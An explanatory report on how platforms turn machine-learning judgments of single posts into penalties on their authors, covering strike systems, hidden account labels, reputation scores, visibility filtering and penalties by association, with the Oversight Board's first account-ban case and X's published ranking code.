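# Keeping AI judgments of posts separate from profiles of their authors

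## Judging a post and judging its author

As part of content moderation, companies that publish what their users write, such as social networks and review sites, use machine-learning models to find posts that break their rules. The models mostly judge posts one at a time, but the results are often attached to the author as a record of violations, a hidden tag, or a smaller audience for all their later posts. Keeping judgments of posts and authors separate means not applying a finding about a post to its author unless the platform has an independent reason to draw a conclusion about that person.

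Suppose a journalist posts a link to a news story about a bill on child-abuse images, with a one-sentence comment. A phrase in the comment resembles phrases common in posts that trade such images, so a model gives the post a high score and the platform's software hides it. An hour later, her account no longer comes up in search, and neither do her posts about football and the local council. Nobody tells her. This example is invented, but the Dutch user Danny Mekić took X to court over a similar case. The platform has misclassified one post and then treated that error as a fact about its author. The second step needs its own justification, and would need one even if the model had classified the post correctly.

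### From a score to an action

A classifier is a model that takes a post and returns a score for a category such as hate speech or spam, typically a number between 0 and 1 representing how likely the post is to belong in that category. Engineers train it on posts that people have already sorted. The score does not by itself determine what happens to the post. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns, one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system determines whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a human reviewer.

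A moderation system acts on a post when the post's score passes a threshold. A service might delete anything above 0.95 and queue anything between 0.7 and 0.95 for a person to review. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, spent two years talking to six companies, including Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, about how this works in practice. It reports in *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023) that a classifier's flag typically comes with a degree of confidence, and that high enough confidence can lead to automatic removal within seconds of publication. Posts with lower scores wait for a moderator and often stay up in the meantime, sometimes with reduced reach.

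Where to put the threshold is a policy choice. A higher threshold means fewer wrongful removals but more violations left up. A company can change the threshold without retraining a model or rewriting a rule. Mark Zuckerberg announced such a change in January 2025, when he said Meta would tune its filters to require "much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). Companies also rely on the score much more in some categories than in others. Ofcom cites Pinterest, where fully automated tools accounted for 99% of spam removals and 3% of self-harm removals in late 2022.

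The journalist's post is the kind that classifiers have traditionally got wrong. Meta's 2022 account gives the example of a false health headline that becomes true when two words are changed, a difference that a person sees at once and a model may miss. Newer systems do better. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that, in one early test, AI systems caught more than twice as much rule-breaking sexual solicitation as human reviewers did and cut the rate of mistakes by over 60%. Some mistakes remain, and a system's designers decide what happens to the author after one.

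### Four routes from the post to the person

An item-level judgment is a decision or score about one post, comment, image or message. An account-level judgment is a decision, label or score attached to an account, and so to the person behind it. Platforms distinguish between the two. X's *Our range of enforcement options* lists action against a specific post, action against an account, and combinations of both. According to the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), platforms commonly remove a post with no further consequence for the user.

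A judgment about a post can affect its author's account in four ways. The most familiar is counting, in which the platform records each violation as a strike against the account and imposes penalties once the strikes reach a set number. A strike may stop counting after a fixed period, called its expiry window. The second is tagging, in which software attaches a label or a reputation score to the account. A label is an internal mark that other systems use when they rank posts or assemble search results, and a reputation score is a number that sums up how far the platform trusts the account. The journalist's account was tagged in this way.

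Feeding back means using the record as an input to the next judgment, so a sentence scores higher when she writes it than when a user with a clean history writes the same words. Summarising, in which a language model turns years of posts into a description of the person or a risk rating, is the newest of the four in its present form. EU data-protection law calls the general practice profiling, which it defines as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. The routes often combine, since strikes can lead to a label and a summary can draw on both.

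### What changes when the judgment is about a person

A post is fixed, so anyone who has it and the rule can compare them, but a judgment about an account usually includes a prediction about future behavior. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) illustrates the difference. It was the first decision on a permanent ban by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation. The banned Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers, and two of its posts showed a bullseye over a journalist's face. Meta's rules prohibit threats of violence that could lead to death, including threats made with images, so the Board could compare the posts with the rule and conclude that both posts broke it.

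For the ban, it had to consider different material, namely the strikes from the previous year and the user's responses to warnings. It found that he showed "no commitment to change his behavior", which is a prediction, and probably a sound one. The Board upheld the ban, which seems unavoidable given the threats. But it also objected that the factors Meta uses, "user behavior and recent activity", are broad enough for two reviewers to reach opposite results on the same facts. When users report an account as a whole, Meta reviews the profile picture, the name, the strike history and a limited number of recent posts. The Board could not point to a rule on how much each should weigh.

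Many judgments about individual posts are guesses too. Goldman (2021), in *Content Moderation Remedies*, gives the example of defamation. To know whether a post is defamatory, a platform would have to know whether it is true, which it usually has no way to find out. Still, everyone can at least agree on which post is in dispute.

Account-level judgments also affect posts that nobody has faulted. According to Goldman, a user whose account is closed loses all the rule-abiding material on it, sometimes access to the same company's other services, and sometimes the ability to log in to outside services that rely on the account. Hiding an account from search does similar but lesser damage, as when the journalist's football posts disappear from search because of a sentence about a bill.

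A judgment about the author is also harder to contest. She can explain what her sentence meant, but she would struggle to show that she is not the sort of person who posts child-abuse material, particularly if she does not know that anybody has suggested it. The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments on the Instagram case, many from people who said that Meta had banned them for child-exploitation content when they had never posted any. Others said that they had received no explanation or had found no working appeal. Nobody has checked these claims, and people with a grievance are the most likely to write in. But under its present charter the Board cannot hear appeals from users who have lost their accounts, and it took this case only because Meta referred it. Meta says that people make the final decision on its internal appeals against disabled accounts.

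### Actors, behaviour and content

People who work in trust and safety sort what they judge using a framework from a paper on disinformation by Camille François, then at the network-analysis company Graphika. *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) separates three things that a deceptive campaign may involve. Manipulative actors are the people or organisations that knowingly run it and hide who they are; her main example is Russian military intelligence. Deceptive behaviour means using techniques that make a few participants look like many, such as networks of automated accounts or paid engagement. Harmful content is the material itself. François observed that American public debate had focused on actors, governments on content, and technology companies on behaviour.

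A platform can judge an account without starting from any post. In March 2019 Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines and said that it was acting on their behaviour, "not the content they posted", because the people running them had coordinated through fake accounts. Later analysis found hate speech and doctored photographs in the material, but the removals did not depend on that. Nobody could have identified the network from a single post. Detecting coordination is one of several reasons why platforms judge accounts, and an argument for separating judgments of posts from judgments of their authors has to allow for it.

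In the journalist's case, the penalty did not match the evidence. The platform had only weak evidence about content, but it penalized her as it would a bad actor or an account that behaves like a bot. It had observed no coordination or false identity, and it had no sign of intent beyond the phrase itself.

François adds that every user can see and judge a post, while the platform holds most of the evidence of coordination and of who runs an account. She calls this imbalance of information "immense", and it makes such mismatches hard to catch from outside. A company that says it acted on behaviour is therefore asking for more trust than one that points to a post.

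### The range of remedies

Platforms can do more than remove posts and ban accounts. Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, collected 36 remedies that at least one service had used and sorted them into five groups. Several groups include remedies for both single posts and whole accounts. He recorded the examples below in 2021, and some of the companies have since changed their practice.

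| Group | Against one post | Against the account |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Facebook puts a warning in front of a graphic photo | |
| Account | | YouTube blocks new uploads for seven days after a strike |
| Visibility | YouTube stops recommending a borderline video | Reddit, until 2015, hid a banned user's posts from nearly everyone else |
| Money | YouTube ends payments for one video | YouTube ends payments for the whole channel |
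| Other | An industry blocklist holds known terrorist images and videos | Uber and Lyft share a list of drivers accused of assault |

The Reddit practice is a shadow ban in Goldman's strict sense, in which the account stays active but only its owner sees what it posts. He notes that people use the term for much else, and a Florida statute applies it to nearly any limit on a user's exposure. The most useful meaning here is in between, where the platform makes an account or its posts less visible without telling the user.

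Goldman advises platforms to act against individual items rather than accounts where possible, because account penalties do unintended damage. He also thinks a platform should match the remedy to its confidence that a violation took place. Courts do something similar when they tailor a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before either side has proved its case, to what they do not yet know. On that view, a doubtful flag calls for a mild remedy, such as a warning screen, which leaves time for more facts to come out.

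A shadow ban is close to the worst choice in the table for a doubtful flag on one sentence. It affects every post the author has written. She is also the person best placed to supply the missing facts, but she doesn't know there is anything to explain. A shadow ban can still seem mild because it deletes nothing.

### Two ways to count mistakes

How much a flagged post reveals about its author depends on how often flags are wrong, which is commonly measured in two ways. Suppose 10,000 of a million posts break the rules, and a classifier flags 9,000 of them along with 990 of the 990,000 posts that break no rule. The false-positive rate is the share of rule-abiding posts that the classifier flags, here 990 out of 990,000, or 0.1%. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged posts that break no rule, here 990 out of 9,990, or about 10%.

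A user wondering whether her next harmless post will be flagged needs the first figure, but a platform deciding how much weight to give a flag on her record needs the second, which is about a hundred times larger. The second figure also rises as the offence gets rarer. If only 1,000 of the million posts broke the rules and the classifier performed as before, it would catch 900 of them and wrongly flag 999 harmless posts, so more than half of its flags would be mistakes. Child-abuse material is probably rarer than spam, so more than half of flags like the journalist's may be mistakes too.

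Meta publishes both kinds of number. According to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), it wrongly removed fewer than one in every 1,000 pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, and about one in every ten removals was a mistake. (The first figure divides by all posts instead of only the rule-abiding ones, but nearly all posts obey the rules, so the difference is tiny.) Meta prefers to report precision, the share of removals that were correct, which is 100% minus the false discovery rate. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the middle of 2026.

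These figures are estimates based on reviewers' second look at a sample of the posts Meta acted on, and Meta's *Precision* (2025) acknowledges that the reviewers sometimes make mistakes. The metric is an average over many kinds of violation, so it gives no figure for any single category. It also covers only content, so it does not estimate how many bans were wrong. Meta does not attach a strike to every removal, but if a platform did so at these rates without further checks, about one in every eleven or twelve strikes would be undeserved.

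## How violations are counted into strikes and account penalties

A strike system is a series of decisions, some made by people and some by software, that runs from the first flag on a post to the closure of an account. A mistake at an early step carries through to the later ones unless somebody catches it, so the number of undeserved strikes depends partly on what a platform does between removing a post and recording a strike.

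### From the flag to the closed account

The process starts with a flag, usually from software. TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026), which the app's American operator filed with California's attorney general, describes software that checks the words, images, title and sound of every post before it appears. Users' reports can also start a review, and the software may send a video with many views to a moderator for a second look.

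TikTok then automatically removes only the most clear-cut violations, such as those involving nudity or youth safety, and moderators decide the rest. The youth safety category would probably cover the journalist's post about the child-abuse bill, so an automated system could remove it before anyone had read it.

The company then has to decide whether the removal counts against the author. According to Meta's *Counting strikes*, this depends on the severity of the violation, the context and the age of the post. Meta gives no strike for most violations in posts more than 90 days old, or for more severe ones in posts more than four years old. It also gives none to people who share their own financial details, though it removes those details to protect them from fraud. If it takes down several posts at once without sending a notice for each, it may count them as a single strike. Meta does not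 state whether a person or a program applies these tests. A program can easily check a post's age, but assessing context takes more judgment.

Bluesky, a social network with about 40 million users, now uses tools that automatically add each violation to the user's record, according to its *Updates to Our Moderation Process* (2025). The total can rise without a moderator looking at the account as a whole.

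The total then determines the penalty, which gets heavier as strikes add up. Meta's *Restricting accounts* gives an unusually precise scale for Facebook. The first strike brings a warning, and strikes two to six bring temporary limits on particular features, such as posting in groups. The seventh stops the user from posting or commenting for one day, the eighth for three days and the ninth for seven. Each strike from the tenth onward brings a 30-day block. Because the number of strikes determines the penalty, a program can impose it without any further judgment about the user.

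Meta told the Oversight Board that it disables accounts "at scale" when they reach a set number of ordinary strikes, or a separate number of severe ones. It can also disable an account for a single sufficiently serious violation, a practice the Board calls "one and done". Meta says that it assesses those cases individually, and internal experts did so in the case the Board reviewed. But many people who wrote to the Board believed that no human had looked at their cases.

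Meta gives posting child sexual exploitation content as an example of a violation that can close an account after one occurrence. If a classifier put the journalist's sentence in that category and nobody corrected it, she could lose her account without first getting a strike, a warning or a temporary block. The Board makes the general point that automated errors are especially serious under "one and done" rules, because losing an account is far worse for the user than losing a post or getting a strike.

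### The rules on five platforms

The five services in the table use the same basic method but differ on nearly every number. The Facebook and Instagram columns combine Meta's published rules with what it told the Board. The YouTube column comes from YouTube's help page on strikes, and the TikTok column comes from the 2026 filing and TikTok's 2025 help page *Content violations and bans*.

| | Facebook | Instagram | YouTube | TikTok | Bluesky |
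|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What earns a strike | A removed post, depending on severity, context and age | As on Facebook | A violation after the first, which usually brings only a warning | Each violation; the first is usually a "warning strike" | Each violation goes on the record with a severity rating |
| Severity | Separate limit for severe strikes; the worst violations can close the account at once | As on Facebook | Strikes count alike; severe abuse can close the channel at once | Limits vary by policy; severe violations can bring a ban at once | Four levels; the top one brings an immediate permanent ban |
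| Count across policies | Pooled | Pooled | Pooled | Separate, by policy area or feature | Pooled |
| Expiry window | One year | One year | 90 days | 90 days | None published |
| Penalties before closure | Warning, feature limits, posting blocks of 1 to 30 days | Warning, loss of live video, removal from recommendations | No uploads for one week, then for two | Temporary loss of features, notice when a ban is near | Warnings, temporary suspensions |
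| Successful appeal | Removes the strike and the restriction | Removes the strike | Appeal available; effect on the strike not stated in the strike rules | Removes the strike | Restores the account's standing and ends any suspension |

TikTok's current rules are mostly those it introduced in February 2023. *Supporting creators with an updated account enforcement system* (de Bailliencourt, 2023) announced separate strike limits for each policy and feature, expiry of strikes after 90 days, and a ban for anyone with a high total across policies and features. The 2026 filing keeps the separate limits and the 90-day expiry but does not mention the overall limit. It adds that TikTok gives more weight to violations of its policy on hateful ideologies than to spam.

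TikTok counts strikes separately because, according to de Bailliencourt, then its head of product policy, almost 90% of repeat violators kept misusing the same feature and over 75% kept breaking the same category of rule. She published no method for these figures. If they are right, separate counts are a somewhat better basis for judging the author, since three strikes for harassing comments are stronger evidence about a person than one strike each for a comment, a song and a spam link. But a classifier that misreads one kind of speech will probably misread it again, and its errors will land in the same category and look like a habit.

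Bluesky's older tools tracked violations policy by policy, but since November 2025 it has recorded them all in one place. Bluesky says it made the change to be more consistent and proportionate. Under a pooled count, a user cannot avoid a penalty by spreading violations across many rules, but someone who has made several small, unrelated mistakes can look like a persistent offender.

How long a strike stays on record matters as much as the number of strikes. A user who earns a strike every four months never has more than one on record at YouTube or TikTok, but always has about three on Facebook, which is enough to lose some features. For a user who earns one a month, YouTube is harsher. The third strike comes after two months and may end the channel, while the same three strikes on Facebook lead only to lost features.

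A short window also limits how long an unnoticed error can do damage. If a user never sees the notice, or gives up on appealing, a wrong strike at TikTok stops counting toward a ban after 90 days. At Meta it counts for four times as long. (Deleting the post does not help, since both YouTube and TikTok keep the strike and may even issue one for a post that the user has already deleted.)

### Published and unpublished limits

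Users need to know the penalty rules to plan around them. YouTube publishes its whole scale. Meta publishes the steps on Facebook but not the number of strikes that closes an account, and its pages differ on when 30-day posting blocks apply. *Disabling accounts* mentions them after five strikes, while *Restricting accounts* says they begin at ten. The Board pointed this out in June 2026, and both versions were still online that summer.

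TikTok doesn't publish how many violations lead to a ban on its main app, although it warns users who are close to one and lets them see their record. TikTok Shop, its shopping service, updated its seller rules in June 2026, and six violations in 90 days now automatically end a creator's permission to sell, according to PPC Land.

When Bluesky announced its new system, it promised that its notices would soon include the policy violated, the severity level, the user's total number of violations and how close the user is to the next penalty. A user who gets such a notice knows more about her own standing than most TikTok users do. But Bluesky has not published the penalty thresholds, so someone with a clean record cannot find out in advance how many violations would lead to a penalty.

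Companies can argue for keeping strike limits secret because people who want to abuse a service will stop one violation short of a limit they know. Limits can also be too generous. An analysis of a bill in the California Legislature cites an allegation that Meta once allowed 17 strikes before suspending accounts engaged in sex trafficking. If the allegation is true, the rule failed badly, because sex trafficking should lead to suspension the first time.

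Meta introduced its present strike scale in 2023 to go easier on ordinary users. Silicon Republic reported that the company had concluded that most people respond to a warning and an explanation, and that heavier penalties should start at the seventh strike. The design depends on the user understanding the warning and on the warning being right.

Since August 2024 Meta has also let Facebook users clear a first strike by taking a short course on the rule, and that December it extended this to its other platforms. According to The Washington Times (2024), a user can do this again after a year without an offence, though not for serious violations such as sexual exploitation. YouTube also offers training, but completing it starts a 90-day countdown on the initial warning.

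The course treats a strike as a sign that the user did not know the rule. In a survey that Meta describes in *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education*, over 44% of Instagram respondents said they had not known it. Over 36% instead answered, "You misunderstood my post." Meta takes the results as evidence that many people break rules unintentionally, which fits the first group better than the second, whose members dispute the judgment of the post itself. The course can clear these users' records, but they have to study a rule they may not have broken, and nobody needs to decide whether they did.

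### The Oversight Board's first account case

The decision on the Instagram user who posted a bullseye over a journalist's face shows how the two ways of closing an account work together. The five posts that Meta referred to the Oversight Board date from December 2024 to July 2025. The journalist complained to people she knew at Meta, who passed her complaint to internal teams twice. After the first time, Meta removed a post that called her a "whore" and added a strike. It identified the two threats and closed the account only after the second.

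By then the account had many strikes for other violations, including hateful conduct and sexual content, and was just below the automatic limit. Meta closed the account because of the threats, under the "one and done" rule, and cited the strikes as additional support.

The Board's decision, published on 4 June 2026, upheld the ban and the removal of all five posts. The Board considered the earlier strikes relevant but not decisive ("not dispositive"). It also faulted Meta's delay for its effects on both the journalist and the account holder. The journalist had been exposed to danger for longer than necessary, and anyone without contacts at Meta would have had no way to force a review. The account holder had lost chances to learn what he was doing wrong and stop, because Meta acted on several of his violations only when it reviewed the whole account.

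That second criticism affects what a strike count can prove. If someone is warned after each of ten strikes, the count shows that they kept breaking the rules despite the warnings. Ten strikes from one afternoon's review of old posts show that they broke the rules ten times, but not how they respond to a warning. So it makes sense that Meta sometimes counts a batch of removals as one strike.

His penalties had also been weak. Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but each restriction only stopped him from broadcasting live. Meta told the Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. Facebook users with ten strikes cannot post for a month, but Instagram users with ten strikes can keep posting until they lose the account. The Board noted that live video is open only to accounts with more than 1,000 followers and that many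 of those never use it. An Instagram restriction may therefore have no practical effect on a user who posts only photographs before the permanent ban. The Board suggested a read-only period, in which the user could log in but not post.

The Board found a similar gap for serious violations, where Meta either closes the account permanently or relies on the ordinary strike system. It thought a long but temporary suspension might sometimes be fairer. Meta already has one for public figures who incite or celebrate violence during unrest, and Meta's *Restricting accounts by public figures* sets its length at between one month and two years.

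The Board also objected that Meta does not publish the full list of restrictions on Instagram accounts, or explain clearly which violations are serious enough for immediate closure. It asked platforms to publish every threshold, including the one for permanent closure, and to tell users what part automation played in a penalty. These principles are not formal recommendations, because the case was a pilot, but the Board expects to make formal recommendations in later account cases. In its first response, quoted by MediaPost, Meta welcomed the decision and pointed out that the Board had upheld the ban.

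### Penalties by association

When Meta closed the Instagram account, it also disabled other accounts linked to the same user. Two of them had posted material about the journalist. For the others, the Board mentioned only the link in its decision. A penalty by association is a penalty for an account's connection to another account or to other people's posts, and an account can receive one without ever having broken a rule.

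Meta's *Account Integrity* policy allows Meta to act against an account because of its links to other accounts. Meta may restrict or disable any account that belongs to the same person as a disabled one. It may close an account that someone has created or repurposed to get around a ban, which it judges partly by comparing the owner and content with those of the old account. It may also act against accounts with a "close linkage" to a network that breaks the rules, though the policy does not define how close the link must be.

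Under *Disabling accounts*, Meta may also act on signals that don't involve a second account belonging to the user, such as liking or saving content that breaks the rules, or belonging to groups that Meta has removed for severe violations. Some people who wrote to the Oversight Board said they had lost their accounts for interacting with posts that Meta had left up. If so, Meta expected them to recognise violations that its own systems had missed.

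A YouTube user whose channel is restricted may not use or create another channel to get around the restriction. If they do, YouTube may close all of their channels and any channel in which they are "repeatedly or prominently featured". A friend who invites a banned creator onto a show every week could lose the show. TikTok's help page lists three kinds of conduct that involve more than one account: opening a new account after a ban for a severe violation, posting further violations on another account, and spreading violations across several accounts. Its *Accounts and Features* guidelines (2024) refer to banning "accounts or account holders", which shows that the penalty is meant for the person.

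Platforms need some rule for penalizing accounts linked to a banned one. Without it, a banned user could open a new account within minutes, and the strikes on the old one would have no effect. Networks of fake accounts, like those Facebook removed in the Philippines, can also be detected only through the links between accounts. But a penalty based on a link adds no evidence about what the second account has posted. If either the original ban or the link is mistaken, the platform can wrongly close the second account.

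A wrong ban can therefore produce more bans. Some people who wrote to the Board said they had opened a new account just to buy Meta Verified, a subscription that promises round-the-clock support, hoping to reach someone who could restore the old one. Others said Meta had closed their new accounts for breaking the rule against returning after a ban. If the first ban was a mistake, so was the second, but on the record the new account looks like evasion. YouTube and TikTok prohibit using other accounts only while the original restriction lasts. Meta's policy does not address what happens to linked accounts when Meta reverses the first ban.

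Meta reversed some account closures in 2026. *Meta restores LGBTQ+ Instagram accounts after unexplained suspensions* (Wells, 2026) describes the return of accounts belonging to venues, publications and community figures that September. A month later, Meta apologised for suspending the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement against President Trump. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that critics accuse the company of censorship because the closures often hit queer and progressive accounts. The restorations are good evidence that mistakes happened, but they do not show whether bias or faulty software caused them. Constantin (2026) blames the software in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, and adds that users can often appeal only to more AI.

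Other cases remain unresolved. InternetUA's *Ваш акаунт в Instagram можуть заблокувати без пояснень* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by The New York Times, describes how Meta closed JuneteenthNY, an account with more than 500,000 followers, and an English-teaching page with almost a million, the latter for alleged fraud. Meta rejected both appeals and did not identify a post that broke the rules. In October 2026 TechRadar's *Meta deleted 20 years of one woman’s ‘digital memories’* reported on a user who had lost her Facebook and Instagram accounts together. According to InternetUA's *Meta заблокувала жінці Facebook та Instagram із 20 роками цифрових спогадів* (2026), she says Meta never told her which rule she had broken and rejected her appeal within minutes.

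Nobody outside Meta can tell whether these closures were wrong or what led to them. A user told only that the account is gone cannot know whether the cause was accumulated strikes, a single severe flag or a link to somebody else's account, and each would need a different defence.

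## Account labels, reputation scores and reduced reach

A user who loses her account knows that something has happened, even if Meta never tells her why, but one whose account has a hidden label may notice only that fewer people reply.

### How visibility filtering works

Visibility filtering means deciding, for each viewer and each part of an app, whether to show a post, hide it behind a warning or leave it out. The best-documented system is X's. The company, then called Twitter, published part of its code in March 2023. In the accompanying notes, it described visibility filtering as a "centralized rule engine" that changes what people see when they request it.

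The process has two stages. In the first, a classifier or moderator finds a problem and adds a safety label naming the type of violation. The label can go on a post, user, direct message or image. Adding it does not itself change what users see.

The second stage starts when somebody opens the app. For each post, the engine collects the labels on the post, any flags on the author's and the viewer's accounts, and the relationship between the two people, such as whether one follows or has blocked the other. It then checks a list of rules in order of priority. Each rule pairs a condition with an action, such as "if the post has label A and the viewer doesn't follow the author, drop it". If no condition is met, the engine shows the post.

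The engine can drop the post, cover it with an interstitial (a warning that the viewer can tap through), attach a notice, or have the ranking system place it lower. Each part of the app has its own list of rules, so X can keep a post out of the For You feed, which mixes posts from followed accounts with recommended posts from other accounts, and still show it on the author's profile.

According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted blog reading of the code that X published in August 2026, X skips 26 checks on a post when the viewer follows its author. Some of these checks use "high recall" classifiers, which X tunes to catch as much spam as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. That tradeoff is reasonable for recommendations, since nobody asked to see those posts. But an author whose post sets off a false alarm will still hear from her followers as usual, and may not notice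 that the post never reached anyone else.

### When the label is on the author

If the classifier labels the journalist's post about the child-abuse bill, the rules hide only that post. If it labels her account, her football posts also match any rule that checks the author's flags.

Because the engine checks labels whenever someone loads a post, an account label covers everything the author has already posted and everything she posts until somebody removes the label or it expires. If she has written 4,000 posts, a mistaken account label affects all of them, while a mistaken post label affects only one. This breadth also makes account labels useful against spammers, because one label covers thousands of near-identical advertisements that the platform would otherwise have to judge separately.

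Twitter used such labels before Elon Musk bought it in 2022. That December, Musk gave selected journalists internal records that became known as the Twitter Files. The records described tools that marked users with tags such as a search blacklist and "do not amplify", as the blogger Clayton Bax recounts in Onyx Digital Intelligence's *X's Reply-spam it's limited, you deserve to know why* (2026). Fortune (2023) reported that the company was limiting entire accounts for the first time. Because the earlier tags also applied to accounts, that can be true only of limits the company had announced.

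Twitter had long denied shadow banning, but according to Fortune it used the term in the strict sense. An account that is missing from search but visible to its followers does not meet that definition, though its owner would probably still object.

In *Freedom of Speech, Not Reach* (2023), Twitter admitted that it had not been transparent about limiting reach and promised a public label on each restricted post, naming the policy that the post might violate. Such a label gives the author something to dispute. Musk had promised in December 2022 that an update would show users whether their accounts had been shadow banned, why, and how to appeal. In August 2026, X began testing a tool that partly does this.

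### Tweepcred, a reputation score from 2023

Twitter labeled accounts for suspected violations and also scored how important they were. The list of components that X published with the 2023 code includes Tweepcred, which uses the PageRank algorithm to calculate a user's reputation. Google's founders developed PageRank to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. Tweepcred applies it to users, so an account scores highly if high-scoring accounts follow it.

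In its basic form the calculation is

PR(u) = (1 − d) × m(u) + d × Σ PR(v) / F(v)

where u is the user, the sum runs over every account v that follows u, F(v) is the number of accounts that v follows, m(u) is a starting weight for u, and d is a constant a little below 1. Each follower divides his own weight equally among everyone he follows. Of two equally weighty followers, one who follows 100 accounts therefore gives each of them a hundred times as much as one who follows 10,000. The computer repeats the calculation until the numbers settle.

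The results are tiny fractions, so the code converted them to a scale from 0 to 100:

Tweepcred = 130 + 5.21 × ln(PR)

The code rounded the result and capped it at the ends of the scale. Because of the logarithm, multiplying the raw figure by ten added about 12 points, whatever the user's starting score. For accounts that followed more than 2,500 people and had relatively few followers, a typical pattern for spammers, the code first divided the raw figure by up to 50, which lowered the score by up to about 20 points.

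Most of this measures popularity rather than conduct, but moderation affected an account's starting weight. A suspended account started with zero, and a restricted account with a tenth of its normal weight. So a restriction that began with one misjudged post could lower the author's reputation and slightly lower the score of everyone she followed, and they would have had no way to trace the loss to her post.

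Twitter said at the time of the 2023 release that it had excluded code that would compromise users' safety or its ability to protect the platform from bad actors. According to its notes on visibility filtering, it had also removed part of the filtering code while it rebuilt that system. Social Media Today reports that X never updated the published code, despite Musk's promises, so Tweepcred is evidence of what the company built, not of how X ranks people now.

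### The code X published in 2026

X published new code in January 2026, but the researchers interviewed in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) thought it gave little useful insight into how the service worked. The 13 August release made the published code 10 to 15 times bigger and included the filtering rules and ranking weights, according to the TechCrunch report reprinted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

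Bax closely read the part of X's published code that looks for spam in replies, and published his findings in Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled*. He quotes function names and constants from a fixed version of the code, so anyone can check them. But nobody outside X can confirm that X runs the published code.

X attaches this label, called RiskyHighVizReply, to the reply, not to the person who wrote it. Two classifiers can lead to it. The first uses Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI, in threads where the original poster or the person being replied to has more than 15,000 followers. Grok scores the reply from 0 to 3, and a zero triggers the label.

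The second looks for coordinated spam, and Bax's account of it shows how many decisions surround the model's judgment:

1. A filter decides whether to examine the reply at all. It skips threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers, threads less than two levels deep, and replies from accounts with a high internal reputation or a grey badge, which X gives to governments and multilateral organisations.
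2. A language model reads the thread, with the posts numbered, and returns the numbers of those it thinks are spam. This model seems to belong to Google's Gemma family.
3. Ordinary code discards the result unless the newest reply is among the flagged posts, at least two posts are flagged, and the thread's original author has not already replied to the person under suspicion.
4. If the finding survives, the software sets the ranking score of every flagged post to zero and tries to attach the label to each.

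This design is fairly careful. The model's output is only a proposal, the third step protects people the original author has already engaged with, and the label stays on the individual replies. The published label format also allows an expiry date and can limit a label to particular countries or viewers, but Bax has not established whether the reply-spam system uses any of these options.

At the last step, before attaching the label, the software considers the author's standing again. If the author has a high reputation or a grey badge, it skips the label but still writes the zero ranking score. Bax concludes that X can demote such an account's reply without leaving a label on record. This could happen to a government ministry that replies in a busy thread, because the Grok classifier, unlike the spam filter, does not exclude grey-badge accounts at the start. Bax does not know how often it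 happens.

The reputation check is called high_page_rank_v2. Bax suspects from its name and similar role that it descends from Tweepcred, but he has found no document that confirms this. If he is right, a score based on who follows whom now helps decide whether a reply gets a spam label.

There is less evidence about labels attached to accounts. X's announcement refers to labels applied to people's "account or posts", so both kinds still exist. The label service that Bax examined looks labels up by post, and the reply-spam code does not label accounts. His reading cannot show which of X's other classifiers label accounts, or whether an account is labelled after a certain number of its posts are.

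### What X held back

X withheld the prompts, the written instructions that tell the language models what to look for. It did so "to reduce gameability of the system", according to a comment in the code that Bax quotes in Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability*. An anonymous guide to the release, *What's missing*, lists further gaps, including some of the rule files, the trained weights of the live ranking model, and several severity cutoffs that X replaced with 9.99. Classifier scores usually run from 0 to 1, so 9.99 is presumably a placeholder.

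Only a few cutoffs are missing, but they matter because without them, an outsider who can see that a rule drops posts above a certain severity can't tell whether it catches one post in ten thousand or one in fifty. The missing prompts are a similar obstacle because they define what counts as spam.

Still, the argument for secrecy is serious, because a spammer with the prompt could test messages against a similar model until one got through. Bax accepts that platforms normally withhold such prompts, and finds no major platform that publishes the ones behind its working classifiers. He mainly objects that X presented the release as "a new standard for transparency". The closest he finds to an exception is Bluesky, which released Ozone, the labelling software its own moderators use, in March 2024 and lets outside groups run their own labelling services. But Bluesky relies more on rules and user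 reports than on one large classifier, so it has less to keep secret.

### The "Under the Hood" download

On the day of the August release, X began testing a page in the app's settings called "Under the Hood", where users can download a file listing the labels X applied to their account or posts over the past month. According to TechCrunch, the page is limited to people who posted at least ten times in that month. Social Media Today adds that X was testing it with a random group of accounts at least a year old. New users would not have qualified, nor would people who had stopped posting because nobody seemed to see their posts.

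In September, X extended the tool to show users when local laws had reduced their posts' visibility (Washenko, 2026). Users can now find out that a government's rules caused a restriction they would otherwise probably blame on X.

The file lists labels, but much of what lowers a post's reach isn't a label. The table combines Bax's reading with *A Like Is Worth 0.5*.

| What lowers the reach | What it applies to | Is it in the file? |
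|---|---|---|
| Safety label on a post | That post | Yes, if X applied it in the past month |
| Safety label on an account | Everything the author posts | Yes, on the same terms |
| Zero ranking score from the spam check | One reply | Probably not; X stores these scores separately |
| Discount for several posts by one author | Later posts in the same feed | No; the ranker calculates it for each feed |
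| Discount for authors the viewer doesn't follow | Each post shown to a stranger | No, for the same reason |

Bax was not in the test group and has not seen a file, so the third row is based on how the code stores the data. If the table is right, an empty file rules out a recent label, but X may still have reduced the user's reach.

The file could still be very useful to the journalist. An account label would explain why her football posts had vanished and give her something definite to challenge. Danny Mekić had to go to court to get this kind of information from X. But she could still be left without an explanation if the one-month window excludes labels that X applied earlier and still enforces.

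### Reddit's contributor score

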